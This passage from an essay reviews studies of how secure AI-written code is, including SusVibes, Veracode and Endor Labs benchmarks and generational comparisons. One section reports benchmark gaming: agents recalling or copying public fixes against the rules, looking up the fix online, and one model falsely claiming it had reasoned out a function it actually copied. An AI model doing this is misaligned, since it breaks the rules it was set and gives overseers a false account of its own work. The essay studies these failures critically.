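The reverse can also happen. If there are several common ways to join text into a database query and only one common way to parameterise it, the unsafe versions' combined probability can make their shared opening fragment the most likely one, even when the parameterised version is the most common single program. Whether a model takes a precaution at low temperature can therefore depend on trivial details such as the order in which people write their lines.

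Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the usual method of temperature scaling "myopic" because it accounts for only the next fragment. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives an example in which lowering the temperature this way makes complete outputs more varied over part of the temperature range, even though each choice becomes more predictable.

Sharpening whole texts exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text, which isn't feasible. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and favouring versions with a higher overall probability under the model. This considerably improved results on mathematics and programming tests, but the programming test checked only whether the code worked. Even a true vote over programs would select the most common one, so it wouldn't add a habit that most authors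 lack.

The chess experiment largely avoids the problem, because a move takes only a few characters. A program can be hundreds of fragments long, so the theorem applies less directly to code than to chess.

### Inferring the author

So far the mixture has been the same for every prompt. Under the suggested-author hypothesis it depends on the prompt, which the hidden-author view expresses as a formula:

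*p*(code | prompt) = Σ *p*(type | prompt) × *p*(code | prompt, type)

The sum runs over types of author. The first factor is the probability that a given type wrote the prompt, and the second is the probability that this type would continue it with this particular code. If each expert is a separate type and every prompt is equally likely to come from any of them, the formula reduces to the mixture *f̄*.

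Suppose specialists make up 10% of authors and parameterise 90% of their queries, while the other 90% of authors parameterise 20% of theirs. Without any clues about the author, the model writes a safe, parameterised query 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27% of the time. Now suppose the file already contains two parameterised queries, and that each author's choices are independent of one another. A specialist would write two such queries with probability 0.9² = 81%, and any other author with probability 0.2² = 4%. Weighted by the size of each group, these become 0.081 and 0.036, so the probability that the author is a specialist is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.036) = 69%. The chance that the next query is also parameterised rises to 68%.

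If the two existing queries had been unsafe, the chance of a safe query would have fallen only from 27% to 20%, because the model already gave an ordinary author the highest probability. At a temperature near 0, a change from 27% to 68% takes the model from never writing the safe query to always writing it. Under this view, developers could use the effect by writing prompts that imply an expert author or by adding quality labels to the training data.

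Andreas tested the basic mechanism with an artificial encyclopedia. One type of author believed one set of statements, a second type believed a different set, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a model on 10,000 short articles without author labels. A simple classifier could then identify the author type from the model's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first type, 89% of what the model wrote matched that type's beliefs.

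Karvonen found something similar in real chess games. The model received only the moves, but a simple classifier applied to its internal activity could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 69.3% on an untrained model with random weights. The trained model had apparently learned to estimate skill because the estimate helps predict the next move.

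To find out whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen recorded the model's average activity in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for skill, which can be added to the model's activity or subtracted from it during a game. The model then played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at its weakest setting:

| Starting position | Skill subtracted | Unchanged | Skill added |
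|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The figures are win rates, with a draw counting as half a win. Subtracting skill could have caused general damage to the model, although it still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. General damage can't explain why adding skill helped so much after a random opening. Karvonen suggests that twenty random moves look like poor play, so the model continues as a poor player would, even though it is capable of better. The skill classifier labelled 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

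A half-finished program full of careless code might affect a model in the same way. But chess makes the inference unusually easy, because a single quality, skill, shows in nearly every move, and care may not be a single quality. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied the difference this makes, using simulated authors who did arithmetic with invented operations. In one version, some authors were usually right about every operation and others were usually wrong. In another, each author was right about a different set of operations. In the first version, where reliable authors formed a recognisable group, the model gave more probability to the correct answer the more reliable the author was. In the second, where there was no such group, its behaviour was much more erratic.

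For code, the prediction depends on whether programmers who parameterise queries also hash passwords, and whether their code differs in other ways. If careful programmers have a recognisable style, a model can infer care from that style and take a precaution the prompt doesn't show. But if different programmers take different precautions, a parameterised query reveals little about how its author would store a password. Protections built into frameworks and libraries make care even harder to infer from code.

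### What post-training changes

Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out post-training, so their theorem describes a model that only imitates. Almost everybody uses models that have also been post-trained. Post-training could change either factor in the formula. It could make the model continue nearly every prompt as one type of author. This is roughly how Marks and colleagues describe the assistant character, though they are unsure how completely it accounts for an assistant's behaviour. Or post-training could change what that author writes. For example, rewarding secure code could make a precaution routine even if hardly anyone in the training data took it.

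## Do models repeat the particular flaws that people make?

If most programmers omit a precaution, a model that imitates them should, in theory, usually omit it too. Researchers can test this by finding code where a programmer introduced a flaw, deleting the flawed lines, and having a model fill the gap.

### Filling the gap in an old file

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, ran this test on an early version of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They took 153 vulnerabilities from a public collection of vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects and their fixes. For each one, they deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, then accepted Copilot's top suggestion. If the flaw was a missing check, they cut the file off where the check belonged. They looked for exact matches with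 the flawed or the fixed code, and three graduate students judged the remaining suggestions without knowing which version was flawed.

Copilot reproduced the original vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%) and the later fix in 39 (25.5%). The other 63 suggestions (41.2%) matched neither, and the researchers didn't check whether those were secure.

Copilot's results varied by type of flaw. For missing input validation, it sometimes reproduced the flaw but never produced the fix. For integer overflows and null pointer errors, it produced the fix more often than the flaw. It also did better on more recent vulnerabilities, producing the fix in 15.7% of cases from 2017 and 40.6% from 2019. The rate at which it reproduced flaws barely changed.

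Copilot may have memorized some of these files, because both versions were public. Asare and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since GitHub had reported that Copilot copies long snippets only about 1% of the time. But that figure covers ordinary use, and copying is presumably more likely when the prompt is the first half of a file from its training data.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a similar design to study ordinary bugs in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. They gave seven models the code that preceded each of 546 known bugs in Java projects, and compared the next line each model wrote with the buggy line and the corrected one. On average, a model produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy completions, 44% were identical to the historical bug (83% for GPT-4o). GPT-4 completed 12% of these lines correctly, compared with 30% of lines in normal code, so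 places where people made mistakes also seem to be harder for models.

We would expect a nearly even split from an imitator that had seen both versions of each file about equally often. We might also expect one from a model that often couldn't tell which version was right, and neither study can distinguish between these two explanations.

### How SusVibes works

SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, gives an AI agent a whole project instead of half a file. They built each task in these steps:

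1. **Find a security fix.** They started with about 20,000 records of repaired vulnerabilities and kept fixes to Python projects that also changed the project's tests. This left about 450.
2. **Go back to the vulnerable version and remove the feature.** An AI agent deletes the flawed code, plus enough of the code around it to leave a coherent feature missing.
3. **Write the request.** A second run of the agent describes the missing feature, with instructions not to mention security. A third run checks that the request covers everything in the repaired version. If it doesn't, the process returns to step 2 and deletes a larger piece.
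4. **Ask the agent under test to write the feature.** It can read the project, run code and revise its work. The researchers delete the project's version history so that the agent can't look up the original.
5. **Run the tests.** The functional tests come from the vulnerable version, and the security tests from the fix.

Five software engineering experts then reviewed the security tests. The final benchmark has 186 tasks from 100 projects and covers 79 types of flaw. The reference solutions change 175 lines on average, so these tasks are much closer to everyday programming than a request for a short function is.

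The agent that got the most tasks working was SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, running Claude 4 Sonnet. Its solutions worked on 57% of the tasks and were both working and secure on 11.8%. Zhao and colleagues also report results for three other models in SWE-agent, grouped by how many files a task involves. Adding up the groups gives these totals:

| Model in SWE-agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share |
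|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 106 of 186 | 22 of 186 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 of 186 | 24 of 186 | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | 40 of 186 | 10 of 186 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 186 | 12 of 186 | 35% |

Each model solved a different set of tasks, so the last column doesn't rank them fairly. But all four models usually failed the tests for the original flaw, even when their code worked.

Two of the agent's failures would have gone unnoticed in ordinary use. The first was in a library that keeps users logged in to websites. The agent's code read when a login session had started and how long it was allowed to last, but never checked whether it had expired, so a stolen session cookie would have kept working long after it should have stopped. In the second, the agent had to turn links in a website editor into HTML. It copied the web address without checking it, so somebody with an editor's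 account could have saved a link that ran a script in an administrator's browser.

The task descriptions don't mention security, but in the main experiments the researchers added a general reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The agents left out these precautions despite this reminder, so the results don't quite measure care in the sense of taking precautions that nobody requested.

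### Why the human score is zero

The researchers chose each task because the original programmer had failed to secure the feature, so the human score is zero by construction. Claude 4 Sonnet's 21% therefore doesn't show that it does better than programmers in general. Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot isn't as bad as human developers because it often avoided mistakes that people had made, but their collection also contains only cases where people made mistakes.

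Suppose programmers forget a certain precaution 20% of the time, at random, and a researcher collects 100 cases where somebody forgot it. The original programmers took the precaution in none of these cases, but equally careful programmers given the same tasks would take it in about 80. If almost everybody forgets the precaution, the new programmers would also take it in close to none. A model that takes it in 21 cases would therefore look careless compared with the new programmers in the first scenario, but careful compared with those in the second.

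We therefore can't tell from SusVibes whether the agents are more or less careful than the average developer. That would require giving the same tasks to other programmers. But every task also has a repaired version, so we can compare the agents with best practice, or at least with a competent repair. The agents fell far short of that standard.

The selection of flaws may also make the agents look less careful than they would on ordinary work. The benchmark includes only flaws that the project's developers missed at first, so it probably covers unusually many precautions that are easy to miss.

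### Comparing human and AI code

A fairer comparison would include human code that nobody had selected for its flaws. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took 507,044 functions from public GitHub projects and gave three models the short description that accompanied each function. They then ran the scanner Semgrep on the human and AI versions. As percentages of all functions, their counts of flagged code are:

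| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 5.7% | 6.1% |

All three models did worse than the human authors, although Qwen nearly matched them in Python. The models may still have been as careful as the average author in their training data, because the human functions came from popular projects, whose authors may be more careful than most. Those authors also knew the rest of the project and could call a function elsewhere that did the risky work safely, while the models were given only a description and, for two of them, the function's opening line. All three models are also old by now.

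*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five AI agents with human ones from December 2024 to July 2025. Pull requests are proposed changes to a project that its maintainers can accept or reject. An automatic search for risky patterns, such as passwords written directly into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

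This doesn't show that the agents were more careful. People chose which tasks to give them and may have kept the most delicate ones. OpenAI's Codex also wrote about 59% of the agent pull requests in the security analysis, so the average mostly reflects one product. The rates for individual agents ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose typical pull request was far larger than the other agents'. Per line of code, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

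The two studies had different results on who does better, but they don't directly contradict each other because they used different models, tasks and search rules. Both also relied on pattern searches, so they reveal little about the missing checks that SusVibes tests for.

### Programmers working with an assistant

User studies avoid the selection problem by giving the same tasks to people with and without AI. The two best-known studies reached different conclusions. *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2022) tested an early OpenAI code model with programmers writing C. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), which reviews both studies, reports that the group with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than the group without.

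*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022) reports a study with five programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

Both studies suggest that the assistant did some harm, and they differ mainly in how much. The difference may come from the tasks, since Sandoval's team studied only C, or from how participants used the suggestions. Sandoval's result is roughly what we would expect if the assistant was about as careful as the programmers it helped. Perry's suggests that it was less careful, or that people checked its code less thoroughly than their own. Neither study measures the model's care separately, because a person decided what to ask for and which suggestions to keep. Both also tested models from 2022,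 so their results may not apply well to current agents, which write whole features with little supervision.

### Do different models share the same flaws?

If models learn careless habits from public code, models trained on similar code should make similar mistakes, and at first sight they do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. The models differed only slightly and made broadly the same errors. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) also reports similar weaknesses across models, for both common and rare types of flaw.

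For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each write the same three office scripts. Nine of 17 kinds of flaw appeared in code from all three models. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine scripts and another AI tool, Claude Code, judged them. The researchers also asked Claude Code for no more than five flaws per script, and it reported exactly five for each, so the totals are a poor measure of how many flaws the models' code contained.

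Two models can also have the same type of flaw in their code without failing on the same tasks. A stricter test counts how often they fail together. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, and their failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is

*F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*.

If two programs fail independently, and one fails five of 20 tests while the other fails four, they should share one failure on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to twelve models and 224 programming problems. Different models failed the same tests far more often than the formula predicts, and two programs from the same model shared even more failures.

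Shared failures limit how much a vote among models can help. When the researchers combined five programs and took the majority answer, average reliability rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. These tests measured whether programs worked, not whether they were secure, but the same problem would affect a vote on security.

Programs written by different people also tend to fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 students independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs' failures coincided much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. At least two of the 48 programs failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115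 expected by chance.

The task required checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many of these failures occurred because programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Researchers had also traced many of the shared failures in the 1986 programs to mistakes in geometry.

The overlap may come from task difficulty rather than shared training data. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks are hard, and that two unrelated models each have a 50% chance of failing each hard task and never fail the others. Each model fails five tasks on average, so the formula predicts 0.25 shared failures (5% × 5% × 100). But both models fail each hard task with a probability of one in four, which gives an average of 2.5 shared failures, ten times as many. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this problem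 by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but tests within each group can still differ in difficulty.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used two large sets of benchmark results to measure how often models make the same mistake. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one set and 60% in the other, roughly double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more often. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this agreement, although some wrong answers may be tempting to anybody. The study didn't look at security, where the equivalent finding would be that models omit the same precaution in the same place.

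Difficulty is also a less convincing explanation for many security flaws than for the geometry problem. For example, a parameterised query is no harder to write than one built by joining strings. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that models consistently failed to guard against overflow when calculating how much memory a C program needs, and suggests that they learned this from public C code, which mostly lacks such guards. The models may plausibly be copying the majority. To confirm this, researchers would need to count how often the guard appears in the training data, and compare how often models take precautions that are equally easy but not equally common.

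Models also have recurring flaws of their own. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that the same model often repeated its flaws across unrelated kinds of web application, and that how often it did so depended on the model. In an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks, Zhao and colleagues compared which types of flaw three models tended to avoid, and 58% of those types weren't shared between models. Much of that difference could be chance, because they could compare the models only on tasks that all three had solved, and there seem to have been few of these spread over many types of flaw. In a related comparison of the same models, the reported secure shares of 17.2%, 20.7% and 27.6% correspond to 5, 6 and 8 out of 29 tasks.

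## Have newer models become more careful?

Public code changes slowly, so a newer model that only imitated it would be about as careful as an older one. If newer models take more precautions, the reason is probably something else, such as post-training. Several groups have looked for a change by giving successive models the same security test. Scores from different tests can't be combined into a single trend because the tests differ too much. In 2026, for instance, GPT-5.5 scored 68% on a test that scans short functions, and no more than 24% on one that runs hidden security tests on whole projects.

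### GitHub Copilot in 2021 and 2023

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), the best-known early study, found that about 40% of 1,689 programs completed by Copilot were vulnerable. Its 89 tasks were short, unfinished programs in which the obvious next lines could introduce a flaw from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous types. Copilot suggested up to 25 ways of finishing each one. The researchers discarded suggestions that wouldn't compile and checked the rest with CodeQL or by hand, looking only for the flaw that the task was meant to provoke.

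The researchers chose tasks where mistakes are likely, so 40% isn't a rate for everyday programming. They also didn't check whether the programs worked. They pointed out that Copilot generates the most likely code, which isn't necessarily the best, so irrelevant details of the prompt can affect the code's quality. But 39% of Copilot's top suggestions were vulnerable, compared with 41% of all its suggestions, so picking the most likely code made little difference on average. This can happen if most programmers write the flaw on some tasks and avoid it on others.

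Two years later, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part with a newer version of Copilot. The vulnerable share fell from 36.5% to 27.3%, but the change was very uneven. Adding up the tasks for three types of flaw gives these counts of vulnerable programs:

| Type of flaw | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 13 of 66 | 0 of 47 |
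| SQL injection | 33 of 57 | 23 of 52 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 20 of 68 | 35 of 57 |

The last flaw, which can let an attacker run code by supplying a doctored file, became about twice as common. Results also sometimes differed between tasks with the same type of flaw. On one SQL task, vulnerable programs fell from 8 of 12 to 0 of 16, while on another they rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27.

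Part of the overall fall may come from how the two teams counted. Both removed duplicate suggestions, but Pearce's team counted programs that differed only in their variable names as separate, while Majdinasab's team merged them. If Copilot wrote the same safe program ten times with different variable names, it could count ten times in the first study and once in the second. Majdinasab's team also used a newer version of CodeQL and couldn't find out which version of Copilot the original study had tested. It is therefore rather uncertain whether the nine-point fall reflects a real improvement in Copilot.

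### Veracode's tests, which don't mention security

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has run the same test on successive models since July 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test's 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model has to write a function from a comment that describes it. Both secure and insecure code could match the description, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then checks the model's code with its own scanner.

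This comes close to measuring care, since nobody asks for the precaution. But Veracode checks only whether the code is valid, not whether it works, so its "pass rate" is the share of tasks on which the scanner finds no flaw rather than a secure share.

The average barely changed in the first year, from 55% at the start to 56% in July 2026 (The Next Web, *AI writes half our code now*, 2026). From 2023 to 2026, the share of valid code rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported its first meaningful gain in the average, to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

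The results for each type of flaw look much less encouraging. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the July and October figures, and the table adds those from the spring:

| Type of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
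| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

These are pass rates, so higher is better. In cross-site scripting, a website shows one user's text without making it harmless, so the text can run as a script in another user's browser. Log injection resembles the forged response header described earlier. A user submits text containing a line break, and the program copies the text into its log, where the second line looks like a genuine entry. For the first round, Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) gave failure rates of 86% for cross-site scripting and 88% for log injection, or pass rates of 14% and 12%. Models have therefore hardly improved on log injection since the series began.

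Vonk also noticed that the rates for individual flaws don't match the overall rate. The four October rates average 50.4%, well below the overall 62%. An unequal number of tasks per flaw could explain this, but the spring update gives each flaw the same number. With equal numbers, even models that passed every SQL and cryptography task would average only about 58% if they did as badly on the other two flaws as the table shows. The spring and July rates also fall short, each averaging about 49% against overall rates of 55% and 56%.

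The headline figure of 56% and the breakdowns may cover different sets of models. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) also suggests this, because in July coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and no mixture of the two gives 56%. If the breakdowns include many older models, they would hide progress by the newest ones.

The scores of the two leaders suggest that this is happening. If Veracode kept its tasks and weighted them equally, a score of 73% means passing about 58 of 80 tasks. At most 40 of those can involve SQL or cryptography, so each leader must have passed at least 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, or about 45%. The best models would then be far better at these two difficult flaws than the table implies, although they would still fail many of those tasks.

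But that may not be recent progress. The October press release gives the previous record as 68%, set by GPT-5.5 in July, but the spring update had already reported 70–72% for GPT-5 models using extended reasoning. GPT-5-chat, the version without reasoning, scored 52%, according to *Why LLMs are plateauing*. The top score has therefore risen by perhaps one to three points, or one or two tasks. The average rose more, but Veracode tested 11 models in July and a different set of 18 in October, so stronger newcomers could raise it even if no company's models improved much. The lowest scores in October were still between 44% and 50%.

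Veracode also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Vonk, Veracode's October post concludes that a mid-range model with the company's scanner beats a top model without a scanner. That interest is a reason to be wary of Veracode's more alarming statements, but it wouldn't lead the company to exaggerate any improvement in the models.

### Agents that are asked to follow best practice

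Endor Labs, another security company, ranks coding agents in its Agent Security League. The company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* describes 200 tasks from 108 Python projects, covering 77 types of flaw. The tasks extend SusVibes, the benchmark of features that programmers once wrote insecurely. FuncPass is the share of programs that work, and SecPass is the share that both work and are secure.

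Unlike Veracode's prompts, the League's include a reminder to follow security best practices, but the agent is not told that a vulnerability exists (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*). The League therefore measures how well agents respond to a general request for care, on tasks where someone is known to have made a mistake.

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that lets the model read files, run commands and revise its work. This table includes only models that ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness:

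| Model in Claude Code | Tested by (2026) | Working | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
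| Claude Opus 5 | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 got roughly similar shares of the tasks working, but Opus 5's working solutions were about three times as likely to be secure. Better programming alone can't explain that difference, which is the clearest sign of improvement in any of the tests. OpenAI's models also improved. In the company's Codex harness, the secure share rose from 29.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

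Haynes credits Fable 5.1 and Astra together with the rise from roughly 30% to 42%, and suggests that their similar scores reflect the difficulty of the problem. But Opus 5 had already reached 44%, and two similar scores are weak evidence of a common limit. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 89 still had the flaw.

The harness can matter as much as the model. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5* reported a secure pass rate of 19.0% for the model in Claude Code. Shortly afterwards, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 29% for the same model in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. But Gemini 3 Pro did better in Claude Code (9.5%) than in Cursor (5.6%).

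A harness can also raise the secure pass rate just by getting more programs to work. GPT-5.5 had similar secure pass rates in Cursor (24.0%) and Codex (22.4%), but 84.9% of its solutions worked in Cursor, compared with 62.6% in Codex. Of the working solutions, 28% were secure in Cursor and 36% in Codex. A chart of the League's best score each month would therefore mix changes in models with changes in harnesses. The table above has this problem too, because Anthropic presumably updated Claude Code during the year.

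Endor Labs advertises its own security product on the leaderboard page. It also integrates its tools with a security programme at OpenAI and announced joint work with Cursor in May 2026, so it ranks the products of two companies it works with. The published test results make favouritism somewhat easier to detect, but an independent rerun would be better evidence.

### When a model remembers the fix

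Every task in the League comes from a flaw whose fix is public. Endor Labs can forbid an agent to look up the fix, but the model may already have seen it during training.

*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how much this can distort the scores. In its first evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5% in Claude Code and seemed to be among the most secure models so far. But some solutions in the League contained comments hundreds of characters long that matched the real fix word for word, or CVE numbers that the task never mentioned. One solution, for the web publishing system Plone, reproduced the original programmers' notes on which file types a browser may display directly. After Endor Labs removed such solutions and corrected its scoring, Opus 4.8 fell to 14.5%.

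Endor Labs counts recall as cheating because its prompt requires the agent to work out the solution from the code. It confirmed 182 cases of cheating across all agents, 137 of them involving recall. In six others, the agent found a repaired copy of the software elsewhere in its workspace. Opus 4.8 once reproduced a function from such a copy exactly and wrote that the copy confirmed what it had already reasoned out, although it had produced no earlier draft. Most of the remaining cases came from two older Claude models that looked up the fix in the version history or on the web.

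A separate correction changed how solutions were scored. The old method counted failed tests and passed a solution if the total was within an allowance for tests known to fail anyway. In a task from the image library Pillow, the allowance was three, so a solution that failed two tests passed, even though one of them was the security test. The new method checks the relevant security tests individually. Correcting such mistakes raised some scores and lowered others, and GPT-5.4 in Codex gained 4.5 points in the re-evaluation.

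Memorized fixes became a bigger problem in November. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had memorized the fix. Endor Labs describes 200 tasks, but its figures for Fable 5.1 (156 working solutions, or 87.2%) imply that it scored only 179. If it also scored Fable 5.2 on 179 tasks, it removed more than a third of the model's solutions. Fable 5.2 took a median of 1.9 minutes per task, compared with 7.2 for Fable 5.1. Memorization could explain the difference, but the newer model may simply be faster.

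After the removals, Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 had the same secure pass rate, 36.9% (Fable 5.1's score had dropped slightly since September). Endor Labs concludes that the newer model is no more secure. But a removed solution appears to count as a failure, so Fable 5.2 could score only on the tasks whose fixes it hadn't visibly remembered. Of its remaining working solutions, 57% were secure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. That comparison isn't fair either, because the remaining tasks may be easier to secure. So we can't tell from the equal scores whether Fable 5.2 is more careful.

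The filter can also miss fixes that a model recalls from training, because it relies on visible traces such as copied comments. If the model recalls the idea of a fix but the output is worded differently, there is no trace to find. This probably favours newer models, since each generation has had more opportunity to train on the same old fixes. Some of the rise from 6% to 37% could therefore come from better recall.

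Compagna acknowledges that human developers also rely on what they have seen before, and that this is fine in ordinary work. A remembered fix does prevent the flaw, but it shows only that the model can reproduce an expert's repair of one file. It is weak evidence of what the model would do in a new project that nobody has repaired. Endor Labs and the SusVibes team are considering renaming variables and rearranging the projects to make them harder to recognise. Testing models only on flaws repaired after their training ended would be more direct, though it would require new tasks for every generation.

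### Comparisons between generations

Another way to measure change is to run an old test on new models. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study in which Ilya Kabanov tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One of his two benchmarks was CyberSecEval, a set of short coding tasks that already had results from 2023 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study but said it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions.

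The newer models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for the older ones. But only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers were both working and secure, and between two-thirds and three-quarters of their working programs still had the flaw the task was designed to expose. On one benchmark, the model with the most working code ranked last for security.

The study clearly shows that models have become better programmers. It provides less evidence about whether they have become more careful, because Lagonsin gives no security figure for the 2023 models. Care would have improved if, say, 20% of the older models' working programs had been secure, but declined if 40% had been.

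*Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, compared model generations more systematically, using four successive models from each of three families: GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3 to Llama 4 Scout. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 119 tasks in CWEval, a benchmark that tests functionality and security separately. The prompts described what the function should do and left security to the model.

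For their main result, the researchers counted a task as solved if at least one of the ten programs worked, and as securely solved if at least one was both working and secure. The security gap is the percentage of tasks solved minus the percentage securely solved. In the newest models, it was 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude and 25.2 for Llama. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that the gap had shrunk by about 22 points since GPT-4 Turbo and by 13 since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The changes for Llama were too small to distinguish from chance.

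The paper understates the improvement in the GPT family. It calls the gains in GPT and Claude marginal, at about five points, but that is roughly the gain from the first step alone, GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. The full gain in the GPT family is more than four times as large. Users may see a bigger difference still, because the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to make it comparable with the older models. But the scores count the best of ten attempts, so a model that is only occasionally careful can still score well.

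The results for individual flaws are more useful for studying care, because they show what share of all the working programs was vulnerable. Here, lower is better:

| Type of flaw | GPT-4 Turbo → GPT-5.2 | Claude 3.5 → 4.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 → Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log injection | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Forged response headers | 100% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
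| Cross-site scripting | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Path traversal | 100% → 0% | 99% → 44% | 100% → 100% |
| Reading past the end of memory | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

In a path traversal attack, an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the folder the program should stay in. (For GPT-5.2, the paper's chart gives 0% and its text 18%.) The extreme percentages partly reflect the small number of tasks. The 119 tasks cover 31 types of flaw, or about four per type, so a single task can greatly change the result for a type. But nearly every working program from all twelve models failed on log injection and forged headers, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

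### Familiar patterns and following the data

In its spring update, Veracode offers several explanations for the lack of progress. One is the majority hypothesis, that models learn the patterns that appear most often in their training data, correct or not. Veracode argues that public code contains thousands of database queries made by joining text and far fewer parameterised ones. But its results don't fit this explanation very well, because models avoided SQL injection in more than 80% of the tasks. Either parameterised queries are more common in the training data than Veracode assumes, or something else in training has made them the usual choice.

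Veracode's other main explanation is that avoiding some flaws requires the model to analyse more of the program. A parameterised query is a familiar pattern and is safe wherever the data came from, so the model can use it without analysing the rest of the program. On this view, preventing log injection requires the model to identify which values come from users and follow them through several functions to the log. Vonk makes the same distinction, and adds that modern web frameworks make text harmless by default, so a model trained on enough recent code will often avoid cross-site scripting too.

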